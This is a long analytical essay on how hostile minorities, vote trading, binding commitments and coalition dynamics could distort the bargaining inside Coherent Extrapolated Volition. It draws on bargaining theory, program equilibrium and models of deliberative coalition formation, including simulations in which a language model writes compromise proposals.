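The calculation assumes that everyone outside the hostile group wants the same future. Disagreement among them makes the hostile group stronger. Suppose they belong to ten camps of equal size, and each camp values only the resources it controls. A camp can expect only a tenth of the future from a peaceful division, but hostile rule would be as bad for it as before. The largest share of the future the camps would give up is p(1 + 10k). With k = 10, a hostile group of 1 per cent could take everything, whereas it could take only 11 per cent from a united majority.

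The calculation also assumes that losing half the future is half as bad as losing all of it. Many people might be nearly as content with one galaxy as with a thousand, which would make them willing to give up more. If people value a share at its square root, a hostile group of 0.1 per cent with k = 100 could claim 19 per cent instead of 10. It could claim only about 5 per cent if they value a share at its square, as they might if their projects need almost everything.

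Finally, p(1 + k) is the most the others would concede, and they might concede less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat the parliament as a problem in bargaining theory. The best-known solution, John Nash's, chooses the agreement with the largest product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

Suppose a hostile group of 1 per cent would value peaceful ownership of the future as highly as cruel rule over it. It will accept any share above 1 per cent, since its fallback is a 1 per cent chance of ruling. With k = 100, the others would give up as much as 101 per cent if they could. If each side counts as one party, Nash's solution gives the hostile group 51 per cent, halfway between these limits. If every person counts as a separate party, the others have 99 times the weight and the hostile group gets only 2 per cent.

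The design of the bargaining can therefore matter as much as the number of hostile people. Counting each person separately reduces the bonus for hostility but doesn't remove it. The hostile share becomes p + kp², so a group of 1 per cent would need k = 9,900 to take everything, instead of 99 under the original calculation. We don't know whether an AI could devise something that bad.

### Yudkowsky's concession and the replies

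In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry accepting Cederborg's objection. His example uses the figures 1 per cent and 100 times, and he concludes that the hostile group could "steal the entire future". He specifies that its members must really want the harm, rather than use it as a negotiating tactic. The argument also requires that the same resources can do most people far more harm than good. He calls the objection more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator fallback. He adds that anyone who could not reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

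The concession covers the fallback rather than every form of CEV. Yudkowsky's original coherence rules, for example, had no lottery.

In forum discussions of the objection, some readers replied that true fanatics are rare. This is a good reply if k is moderate, since with k = 100, one hostile person in 100,000 could claim only about 0.1 per cent of the future. But a higher k can offset rarity, and a single person among 8 billion could claim everything if k reached about 8 billion. Another reader argued that human preferences are bounded, so beyond some point further torment hardly makes an outcome worse. A bound might rule out a k of 8 billion but could still allow a k of 100.

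Others expect the hostility to disappear on reflection, because they think people who advocate eternal torture are confused. CEV relies on this hope more generally, as in the case of Fred and Steve. Nobody has evidence about how often such wishes would survive reflection, and under this fallback even a few hostile people matter. If 10 per cent of people begin with such a wish and reflection removes it from 99 per cent of them, 0.1 per cent of all people remain hostile. With k = 100, they could still claim a tenth of the future.

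A further reply is that k may be close to 1 in a future full of engineered minds, because designers could make them as capable of happiness as of suffering. A hostile group of 1 per cent could then claim only 2 per cent. But k measures how the deliberators value the outcomes, and they might still give torture much more weight than an equal amount of happiness.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

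One proposed repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. Nobody could then vote for torture. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg calls the proposal incoherent. With billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make someone worse off, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

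Whether the list is empty depends on what "worse" is compared with. Compared with a world where the AI does nothing, doing nothing makes nobody worse off, but it is hard to find anything else that qualifies. A fanatic who thinks heretics deserve to suffer becomes worse off by his own standards whenever the AI cures one. Any plan that included the cure would have to compensate him, and the more he hated heretics, the more compensation he would require. He could therefore still benefit from his hatred, even though the repair would stop him from threatening torture.

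### Removing the lottery

If delegates stop acting as if chance decides the vote, a tiny group has nothing to threaten the others with. But Cederborg points out that a solid majority can then do whatever it likes again.

A compromise would be to keep the lottery but ignore any option with less than, say, 5 per cent of the votes. A group of 1 per cent would then have no power, whether it was hostile or harmless. Small groups, including hostile ones, would have a reason to merge until they reached the threshold. A hostile group with exactly 5 per cent could take everything if k were 19 or more.

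The designers could also choose a fixed fallback, such as an equal share of resources for everyone and a ban on using them to harm others. Hostile people could then claim no more than their own share. But this fallback suits people who want things that are easy to divide. Someone whose main aim is to protect all animals, including those on other people's land, would gain little from an equal share. The designers would again have to define harm.

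### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own repair changes which preferences the AI counts. The AI would ignore a preference about any person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would no longer count, so they could threaten nothing worse than keeping resources for themselves. In the simple calculation, k falls to 0 and a group of 1 per cent can claim only 1 per cent.

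Cederborg thinks the rule would work under any common-sense reading of its terms, but some cases are difficult. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain will save Steve's soul would describe his wish to inflict it as concern for Steve's well-being. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. In Cederborg's example, the lesser punishment is to create and torment vast numbers of new minds. If the fanatics want this to hurt Steve, the rule excludes the wish. If they want a world that contains suffering heretics, the wish may not be about Steve. And if Steve beats his children, other people's wish to restrain him is partly about him, and he would not approve of it.

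In his later essay, Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give each person this kind of influence. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy or how the group should make decisions. An AI that gives Dave a meaningful say over preferences about himself will leave him alone, so it will not be doing what the group wants.

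The example shows that the two principles can conflict, but not how often they would. Real deliberators have views about autonomy and might choose to leave people like Dave alone. Cederborg would reply that Dave should not have to depend on that choice. He considers this kind of say necessary for a safe design, but far from sufficient.

### Testing each coalition against its complement

Cooperative game theory also has ways to divide gains without a lottery. The Shapley value gives each person the average of what they add to a coalition, taken over every order in which people could join. Calculating it requires a number for what each coalition is worth. The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value, derives these numbers from an imaginary contest between each coalition and everyone outside it, in which each side tries to maximise its own total benefit minus the other side's. The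 results are used only to divide what everyone can achieve together.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum essay by Diffractor, warns that this method encourages people to invent ways of hurting each other. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can each produce 10 units of a transferable good, for a total of 30. Ana then acquires a weapon that can destroy 12 units belonging to each opponent, without losing anything herself. Her CoCo value is the average of her results alone, with one partner and with everyone.

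| Ana's side | Opponents | Result without the weapon | Result with the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben and Cleo | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − (20 − 24) = 14 |
| Ana and one partner | The other person | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − (10 − 12) = 22 |
| All three | Nobody | 30 | 30 |
| **Ana's CoCo value** | | **10** | **22** |

Ben and Cleo each drop from 10 units to 4. Each gives Ana 6 units, half the damage she could do, although she never uses the weapon. The proportion is the same in Diffractor's two-person example, where you can demand $500 if you acquire an option that means nothing to you but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid.

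How well the Shapley value resists threats depends on how a coalition's worth is defined. If its worth is what it produces when outsiders don't attack it, each person gets 10 units and Ana gains nothing from the weapon. If its worth is what it can be sure of keeping under attack, Ana gets 22 again.

Under the random-dictator fallback, people gain bargaining power from wanting to harm others, whereas under the CoCo value they gain it from being able to harm others, even if they don't want to. Replacing the random dictator with the CoCo value could therefore make the problem worse, since every deliberator would have a reason to look for threats they could make.

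### Fallbacks that people would choose for their own sake

Diffractor blames one of the CoCo value's assumptions, that an extra option should never leave a person with less. The game of Chicken shows why this can fail. Two drivers head towards each other, and one's car was built without a steering wheel. He cannot swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If his car had a wheel, the opponent could demand that he sometimes swerve too.

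Without that assumption, negotiators could use a Nash equilibrium as the fallback, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. A correlated equilibrium is a broader version in which the players can coordinate using a shared source of randomness. Diffractor prefers it, partly because it is easier to compute. The negotiators then split the gains from agreement evenly. If firing the weapon left Ana even one unit worse off, she would not fire it in this fallback, so it would no longer affect the bargain.

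An equilibrium fallback removes threats that people make only as a tactic, but it does little to answer the original objection, which concerns people who mean their threats. Cederborg's fanatics value punishing heretics for its own sake, so punishment can be their best action when talks fail. To deal with both kinds of threat, a designer would need to combine the fallback with something like Cederborg's rule about which preferences count.

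Diffractor presents the idea as a possible way forward rather than a solution. There are usually many equilibria, and the choice among them can decide who gets most of the gains. With more than two people, it is also unclear what a coalition is worth, since a group of 51 could be much stronger against 49 separate individuals than against the same 49 united. One commenter adds that people would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining so that the equilibrium favoured them. The method also fails against anyone who can commit in advance to carrying out a threat even if doing so hurts them.

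## Whether deals between idealised deliberators would hold

Commitment matters for friendly deals as well as for threats. In the earlier example, proposal X gives Ana 3, proposal Y gives Ben 3, and each proposal leaves everyone else 2 worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben promise to support each other's proposals, and X comes to a vote first and passes with Ben's support. When Y comes up, Ana ends with 1 if she keeps her promise and 3 if she breaks it. If Ben expects her to break it, he will vote against X and no trade will take place.

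Voting on both proposals at the same time doesn't solve the problem. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second, with Cleo voting against both.

| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps the deal** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **Ana breaks it** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben each get more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It also blocks useful trades. If each opponent of a proposal lost only 1, the trade would raise the group's total, but Ana could still get 3 by cheating instead of 2 by keeping her word.

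Casella and Palfrey's model avoids the problem because voters exchange ballots permanently. Combining X and Y in one bill also avoids it, and Casella and Macé treat this as an implicit vote trade.

### Repetition, reputation and institutions

Legislators who trade often can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with them again. Suppose Ana and Ben repeat the same trade, with probability d of another after each one. If both always keep their word, Ana expects 1/(1 − d) in total. If she cheats, she gets 3 and nothing afterwards. Keeping her word is therefore at least as good when d is 2/3 or more.

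Repeated dealing is less effective at sustaining bargains when one side collects its benefit first. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, imagine a vote trade between legislators who want dams and others who want a regulatory agency. Once built, a dam needs no more votes, but the agency needs support every year, and a later Congress may amend or abolish it. They argue that reputation alone cannot enforce such bargains, so legislatures develop institutions that make them last.

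Personal ties may also help deals hold. *Logrolling in Congress* compares roll-call votes in the US Congress with members' connections from their school years. Connected members tend to vote together, depending on how much a bill matters to their own agendas. Idealised deliberators who had grown up together would have many such ties.

The need to enforce a deal also affects who takes part in it. Volden and Carrubba (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, modelled a foresighted legislature that chooses its own voting rule. Its coalitions could range from a bare majority to everyone, but were always "just large enough to sustain cooperation". *Generous legislators?* models a repeated game in which outsiders who lose from a trade without benefiting may break it up, and Cleo, who loses 4, would have good reason to try.

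Idealised deliberators might have thousands of years of simulated time and great patience, which would give repeat traders a strong reason to keep their deals. But the procedure has to end. If everyone knows which vote is the last, nobody can punish cheating on it, so both traders cheat. Cheating on the vote before it then puts no future cooperation at risk, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first vote. A random stopping time would restore the incentive to keep deals.

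Once there is a verdict, a deal is easier to enforce than in Congress because the AI carries out every part of the verdict. The supporters of the dams cannot abandon the agency later unless some coalition has the power to reopen the verdict. The deal is most vulnerable before the verdict, when deliberators could break their promises to vote for the package.

### Commitments that read each other

Idealisation could strengthen that promise by letting deliberators see how the others will decide. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the others before it chooses an action. The programs form an equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

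Suppose Ana and Ben each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, break it." Both programs keep the deal, and Ana and Ben get 1 each. If Ana submits anything else, Ben's program votes against X, so the most she can get is 0. Neither can now gain by cheating, even though they vote only once and never meet again.

Tennenholtz proved that many other agreements can hold in the same way. As restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the theorem is that an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. This shows which deals are possible but doesn't predict which one people will make. Two programs that always vote sincerely are also in equilibrium.

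Deals are fragile if each party cooperates only with an exact copy of its own program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that follow the same rule but are written in different programming languages, and so defect against each other. Idealised versions of two different people would hardly have identical code. One fix is for each program to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. But proving anything about a very complicated program, such as a large neural network, may be impossible, and a simulated brain would probably be no easier.

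In another repair, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. That program may simulate the first one in turn, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program cooperates, so every program before it does too. With three players the chain branches, because each program has to simulate two others, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every agreement that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

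Some deals may hold even when deliberators know only part of what there is to know about one another. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only a belief about which program it was facing. In their computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time. The experiments used small programs rather than simulated people, but the results suggest that a designer can weaken or strengthen deals by choosing how much deliberators learn about one another.

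### Agreements that survive further deals

Program equilibrium means only that no player can gain by cheating alone. Ana and Ben's programs meet this condition, but Ana and Cleo could still agree to pass X and defeat Y, an outcome they both prefer. Their two votes are enough, whatever Ben's program does.

Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test in 1959: an agreement is stable only if no group could gain by departing from it together. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider this too strict, because a side deal that would itself fall apart should not count against an agreement. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already addressed the problem for players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. They call an agreement coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing departure that benefits all its members. A departure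 is self-enforcing if no smaller group among those departing could gain by a further self-enforcing departure.

Sincere voting on X and Y fails Aumann's test, since Ana and Ben would both gain by trading. But their trade is not self-enforcing, because either of them could then gain by cheating. No other group can make all its members better off, so sincere voting is coalition-proof. If people can talk but not commit, the theory predicts no trade here.

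The result is different when the deliberators divide one unit of computing power. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each name a division, and the AI carries out any division that at least two of them name. If no two agree, nobody gets anything. Whatever division they settle on, some pair can name another that gives both of them more. Neither member of the pair could then gain by switching alone, so the side deal is self-enforcing, the original agreement fails, and no division passes the test. People sharing out a resource want to vote for their joint proposal, whereas vote traders have to vote for something they dislike.

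Shared randomness can also make an alliance stable. In Moreno and Wooders's example, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. No equilibrium is coalition-proof if the players choose independently. For instance, when everyone picks at random, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, but they would break even if they both chose heads. If they instead both follow a coin toss that player 3 can't see, they break even without becoming predictable, and no group can do better.

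### The first pair to sign

Binding commitments end the cycle over the computing power, but they favour whoever signs first. If Ana and Ben irrevocably agree to take half each, Ben cannot then accept Cleo's offer of 0.6. Ana and Ben succeed because they acted quickly, whatever the merits of their arguments. Anyone who wants to think for longer risks exclusion, which is a problem because the procedure is meant for reflection.

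Deliberators who commit too quickly can also make incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they conflict.

Before anyone signs, all three deliberators might prefer an equal split. If each pair is equally likely to sign first, and the pair that signs splits the unit evenly, each person has a two in three chance of getting half and a one in three chance of getting nothing. That averages a third, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed third. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to two great powers, each with a 50 per cent chance of seizing nearly all future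 resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each power values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

People would have to make such deals before they know who would win, and perhaps before they have reflected much. Forethought's essay warns that they may later find their own reasoning was flawed. It cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia distributed in the 1990s, which most people sold almost immediately for trivial sums. It suggests safeguards such as letting each person stake no more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources, and voiding deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known.

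Designers would have to decide how to treat promises that real people made before the extrapolation began. CEV would presumably set aside a promise that someone rejected on reflection. But if reflection can cancel promises, nobody can rely on them, and that includes a promise of an equal split that would have protected Cleo.

### Acting alike without contact

A designer could isolate the deliberators so that they cannot make offers, sign agreements or inspect one another, but those who reason alike might still reach the same decision. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other participant and taking $5 for themselves. Each person does better by taking the $5, whatever the others do. But each gets only $5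 if everyone takes it, and $38 if everyone gives.

If the 20 are exact copies in identical circumstances, and none of them chooses at random, they will all choose the same way, so a copy who gives can expect $38. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to give. Those who count only what a choice causes would take the $5, since one copy's choice does not affect what the others choose.

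People who accept the reasoning don't need to be exact copies. Suppose Ana's decision to give raises each of the other 19 people's probability of giving by d. She gives up $5 and her expected gain is 38d dollars, so giving benefits her on average if d is above about 13 percentage points.

Ana and Ben could trade votes in this way. If she believes he thinks as she does, she can support Y, expecting him to support X. But each has to guess which trade the other has in mind, and with 30 questions there would be a great many possible trades. Members of a bloc have less to guess. In the earlier Borda example, B could win only if at least 21 of its 40 supporters ranked A last. If the 40 are near-copies who know roughly how everyone else will vote, each can expect the rest to think of ranking A last too.

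Oesterheld thinks this reasoning matters little in ordinary life, where people usually have better evidence about what others will do. Idealised deliberators derived from different people may also reason differently. But idealisation might make them more alike by removing errors, and Christiano's copies would start out identical. The more alike the deliberators are, the weaker a safeguard isolation is.

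### When the question has a right answer

Voting together can also make the majority less reliable when deliberators are judging a question with a right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If 51 of them always vote alike, their shared opinion decides the result, and the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

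| Judges who move as one | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 51 | 60% |

A bloc of 31 does almost as much damage as a bloc of 51. When the bloc of 31 is wrong, the majority will be wrong if at least 20 of the other 70 judges make the same mistake, and on average 28 of them will.

The damage depends on how the bloc forms its opinion. If 51 judges vote among themselves and then all support the winning side, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If they follow one leader, or are copies who would all make the same error, they are right 60 per cent of the time. Vote trading harms the result in a different way, because a vote that Ben casts for X as part of a deal is no evidence of whether X is right.

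Independence helps only if the judges are better than chance. If each of the 101 were right 40 per cent of the time, a majority voting independently would be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and a bloc of 51 would make a correct verdict more likely.

### Would idealised people want to deal?

Some idealised people might refuse to trade votes. Someone who thinks of a vote as an honest statement of what is right would see a traded vote as a lie. Others might object to a bargain that leaves Cleo worse off when she had no part in it. CEV also extrapolates people towards who they wish they were, and few people wish they were better at trading votes.

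But reflective people might also value bargains. In a moral trade, people with different moral views exchange concessions so that each considers the result better. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people who each control a galaxy, one who wants societies to be blissful and one who wants them to be free. Both could gain if each made their own galaxy a little more like what the other wants. The trade could at most roughly double how well each does, even if both galaxies gave each of them nearly everything they wanted.

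The gains can be much larger when many people share a value. The same essay describes a million people who each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values the simulations 1,000 times as much as the same quantity of flourishing, so without an agreement everyone chooses simulations. If all million people switch to flourishing, each gives up something they value at 1,000 and receives something they value at 1,000,000. A person who refused to bargain on principle would turn down a thousandfold improvement by everyone's standards, including their own.

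This agreement also needs enforcement. Each person would rather leave the switching to everyone else, because switching costs them 1,000 and brings them only 1. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would easily solve the problem, and suggests that people might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good. Governments usually solve such problems through taxation, and a verdict that bound everyone could solve this one. The large gain also depends on people valuing each additional galaxy as much as the last. A value that everyone shares could still be a bad one, such as sadism.

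In its essay on early agreements, Forethought argues that voluntary deals benefit the people who make them and hurt nobody else. Ana and Ben's trade does hurt someone, because Cleo loses 4. A considerate person could therefore welcome the agreement about the galaxies and refuse the trade. The choice is harder if Ana believes that X would prevent enormous suffering, because she may then feel obliged to trade votes for it however much Cleo loses. Reflection might make people less selfish but more willing to bargain for a cause, so good motives do not reliably prevent vote trading.

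### Isolation and supervised negotiation

Isolation works best against deals that depend on contact or inspection. When programs learn nothing about one another, the model of Duclaux and colleagues reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating is always the better choice. But isolation has to start early, because real people could agree on how to vote before the AI scans them, and their idealised versions might remember the agreement. Isolation would also rule out the agreement about the galaxies and much of the growing up together that Yudkowsky wanted.

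A designer could isolate deliberators for only part of the procedure. The deliberators could first judge alone the questions that have right answers, which would preserve the independence that the jury theorem requires. They could then negotiate over what they want. This would work less well if they foresaw the negotiation, since they could distort their judgements to improve their bargaining position.

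The designer could provide a negotiation channel that a supervising program monitors. The program could show every offer to everyone, so that Cleo could respond. It could also keep agreements from becoming binding before a common deadline, so that nobody won just by signing first. With an empty core, however, whoever made the last offer before the deadline might still win through timing.

The supervisor could also refuse to enforce agreements that harm outsiders. It would then reject Ana and Ben's trade and accept the agreement about the galaxies. But like the rule allowing only Pareto improvements, this test would block almost everything in a population of billions. The supervisor would therefore need a looser test, and whoever wrote that test would decide which alliances could form.

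Deliberators might also trade votes without an explicit offer. If Ben announces that he now finds X convincing, and Ana soon says the same about Y, the supervisor may be unable to tell whether they changed their minds or made a deal. Secret ballots would make an unspoken deal riskier, because in a large assembly Ben could not check how Ana voted. Secret ballots would help much less if he knew her well enough to predict her vote.

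## How discussion builds or dissolves coalitions

Discussion could still change alliances even if a supervising program blocked every bargain. It may help people find a proposal that several groups can accept, which builds coalitions even if nobody changes what they want. It may also change what people want, and so resolve the disagreements that made a coalition worth joining.

### Coalitions that gather around proposals

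*United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models the search for a widely acceptable proposal. Deliberators, proposals and the status quo are points in a space. A deliberator approves a proposal if it is closer to his position than the status quo is. Each deliberator belongs to one coalition at a time, and each coalition backs a single proposal that all its members approve. Anyone who approves no proposal stays with the status quo.

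Coalitions can change in four ways:

- One deliberator moves to another coalition that is at least as large as his own.
- A whole coalition joins another and adopts its proposal.
- Two coalitions merge behind a new proposal.
- Two coalitions compromise. Those members who approve a new proposal leave to back it together, and the rest stay behind. The new coalition must be larger than either of the old ones.

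Discussion succeeds if it ends with a most widely approved proposal backed by everyone who approves it.

Suppose ten deliberators disagree about a single quantity, now set at 0. Three want 1, four want 5 and three want −1, and each group starts as a coalition behind its favourite. The four approve of 1 because it is closer to 5 than 0 is. But none of them will switch alone, because that would mean leaving a coalition of four for one of three. If all four switch together, seven people back 1. When the options lie on a line, letting whole coalitions join others always succeeds, because anyone who approves of a change also approves of any smaller change in the same direction.

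Proposals can also form a tree that starts from the status quo. Suppose the status quo is a ban on copying minds, which could be replaced by a general permission, and then by permission with or without votes for the copies. Someone who wants votes for copies and someone who wants none may each prefer the ban to the other's favourite, yet both may approve the general permission. If neither of their coalitions backs it yet, the two have to merge behind it as a new proposal, and merging always succeeds on such a tree.

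A merger needs everyone's approval, but in a space with two or more dimensions, a few people in each coalition may reject the proposal that would unite the rest. A compromise can go ahead without those few. Elkind and colleagues prove that compromises between two coalitions always succeed in a continuous space with any number of dimensions, as long as every point in it can be proposed.

| Available proposals | Moves that always succeed | Moves that can fail |
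|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | Whole coalitions joining others | Individuals switching |
| Branches from the status quo | Merging behind a new proposal | Joining an existing proposal |
| All points in a continuous space of two or more dimensions | Compromises between two coalitions | Merging |
| Answers to two yes-or-no questions | Compromises between two coalitions | Merging |
| Answers to three yes-or-no questions | Compromises among three coalitions | Compromises between two |
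| Answers to four yes-or-no questions | Compromises among five coalitions | Compromises among four |

Success in this sense is a modest achievement because, in a continuous space, halving the size of a change never loses a supporter. A tiny step away from the status quo is therefore always among the most widely approved proposals. The four people who wanted 5 ended up backing 1. Although a verdict found this way would offend few people, it might correct very little.

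### How five people get stuck

Yes-or-no questions cause trouble because they have no intermediate answers. The following example is adapted from Elkind and colleagues, with invented names and questions. Five people must decide whether to allow copying minds, merging minds, and leaving for places beyond the reach of shared law. All three are now banned. The distance between two packages of answers is the number of questions on which they differ.

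| Person | Wants to allow | Coalition's proposal | Approves copying only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Copying | Copying only | Yes |
| Ben | Exit | Exit only | No |
| Cleo | Copying and exit | Exit only | Yes |
| Dan | Merging | Merging only | No |
| Eve | Copying and merging | Merging only | Yes |

Three of the five would rather allow only copying than keep the status quo, and no other package has as much support. But Cleo won't leave Ben for Ana, because she would still be in a coalition of two. Eve won't leave Dan for the same reason. Cleo and Eve could both back allowing everything, but they would also be a coalition of only two. No pair of coalitions can produce a group of three, so discussion stops without a majority. If all three coalitions negotiated at once, Cleo and Eve could join Ana together.

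The outcome also depends on who talks to whom first. If everyone had started alone, Cleo and Eve might have joined Ana one after the other and given copying its majority. But if Cleo had met Ben first and Eve had met Dan first, the five would have been stuck without a majority. The early alliances would have decided the result even though nobody had traded a vote or lied.

With more questions, more coalitions may have to negotiate at once to guarantee success. Elkind and colleagues show that the number needed for d questions is at least d and at most 2^(d−1) + (d + 1)/2, so for ten questions it is between 10 and 517. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) proves that the number grows exponentially, to at least 494 coalitions for 109 questions and at least about 30 million for 271.

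Discussion can also take extremely long. With n deliberators, a series of two-coalition compromises ends after at most 2ⁿ steps, but a badly ordered series can take roughly 2^(√n/2). For 10,000 deliberators, that is about a quadrillion compromises. In a continuous space, a well-chosen order needs at most n² + 1, or about 100 million. But no method can find even the next compromise quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

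Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg deliberately constructed these worst cases, and real or idealised populations might do much better. When there are few questions, an AI that knew everyone's position could also skip the coalitions and count how many people approve each package. Twenty yes-or-no questions make only about a million packages. In the five-person example, the AI would find the majority for copying immediately.

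### If people prefer smaller coalitions

Cleo and Eve get stuck because the model assumes that people want to be in a large coalition. Among the proposals they approve, people care only about how many others support each one, so they will give up a favourite for a more widely supported proposal that is barely better than the status quo. Elkind and colleagues motivate this assumption in the 2022 paper with opposition parties that unite against a government that has kept power by unfair means. Idealised deliberators may have no such common opponent, and might care much more about which improvement they get.

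The assumption also guarantees that discussion ends. Coalition sizes can be listed from largest to smallest. If two coalitions of three form a compromise group of four and leave one person behind in each, the list changes from 3, 3 to 4, 1, 1. Each compromise produces a list that ranks higher than the previous one when the largest coalitions are compared first, so no earlier arrangement can return.

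This proof fails if people prefer small winning coalitions. In the earlier example of dividing computing power, where any two of Ana, Ben and Cleo can decide, people who want the largest coalition would keep to an equal split, but people who want the smallest winning one, as Riker expected, would drop someone and restart the cycle of offers. Discussion would then help people find partners for excluding someone.

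If people didn't care about size at all, Cleo would be willing to join Ana even though her new coalition would be no larger, and Eve could then join them. This indifference helps the majority form here, but the general proof that discussion ends no longer applies.

### Compromises written by a language model

The model does not specify where compromise proposals come from. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, used a language model to write them, and let people join smaller coalitions. In their simulations, each person had an ideal sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. GPT-3.5 wrote these sentences too. A separate program turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that the distance between two lists represented how much the sentences differed.

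Briman and colleagues ran simulations with between 10 and 1,000 people, who all began alone. In each round, a mediator chose two coalitions and asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined their positions. It then proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, giving more weight to the larger coalition. Members voted on whether to move, and the process stopped once a coalition included a majority. The researchers measured how many rounds this took and how far the final sentence was from its supporters' ideals.

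| What the mediator requested | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Ten combined sentences (best of three prompts) | 4.8 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Groups clearly reached a majority sooner when the compromises were well chosen. But even random sentences eventually won a majority, so majority support is little evidence that a compromise was good.

Some versions of the simulation imposed discipline, letting members leave a coalition only if enough of it approved the new proposal. This brought the winning sentence closer to its supporters' ideals on average. But when simulated people also refused anything worse for them than the status quo, some runs had no majority after 10,000 rounds. All the other combinations of rules produced a majority. Ignoring coalition size therefore didn't prevent agreement in these simulations, though nobody in them preferred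 a small coalition.

The mediator would have a lot of power in an extrapolation procedure, because several majorities may be possible and the process stops at the first. The choice of which coalitions to pair can therefore determine who wins. Choosing coalitions far from the centre also produced final sentences that were further from their supporters' ideals. No human voters took part, and the results depend on the assumption that the distance between two sentences reflects how people would judge them.

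### Seeing a question along one dimension

In these models, people keep their preferences and change only their allies. Another hypothesis is that discussion changes preferences in a way that removes voting cycles. The political theorist Christian List proposed that people who still disagree may come to agree on what they disagree about, which he called meta-agreement. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, sets out the steps this requires: people must find one dimension that captures the issue, agree on where each option lies along it, and rank the options by how close they are to their own favourite.

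Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can ban mind-copying, license it or leave it free.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban, license, free | Ban, license, free |
| Ben | License, free, ban | License, free, ban |
| Cleo | Free, ban, license | Free, license, ban |

Before discussion, two of the three prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to freedom, and two prefer freedom to a ban. Through discussion, they come to see the issue as how much liberty to allow. Nobody's favourite changes, but Cleo, who still wants freedom most, now ranks licensing second because it is closer to freedom than a ban is. Licensing now beats both other options, so no majority has a reason to unite against it.

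Whether this improves the verdict depends on why Cleo changed her ranking. She may have ranked licensing last because she expected officials to sell the licences. If she learned from the discussion that this fear was mistaken, her new ranking is better informed. If she only learned to think about liberty and ignore corruption, the group has removed the cycle by overlooking a good reason. Sahrani describes a related objection by Ottonelli and Porello that someone who accepts the reasons at both ends of a dimension may start to care about the balance between them, which adds a second dimension.

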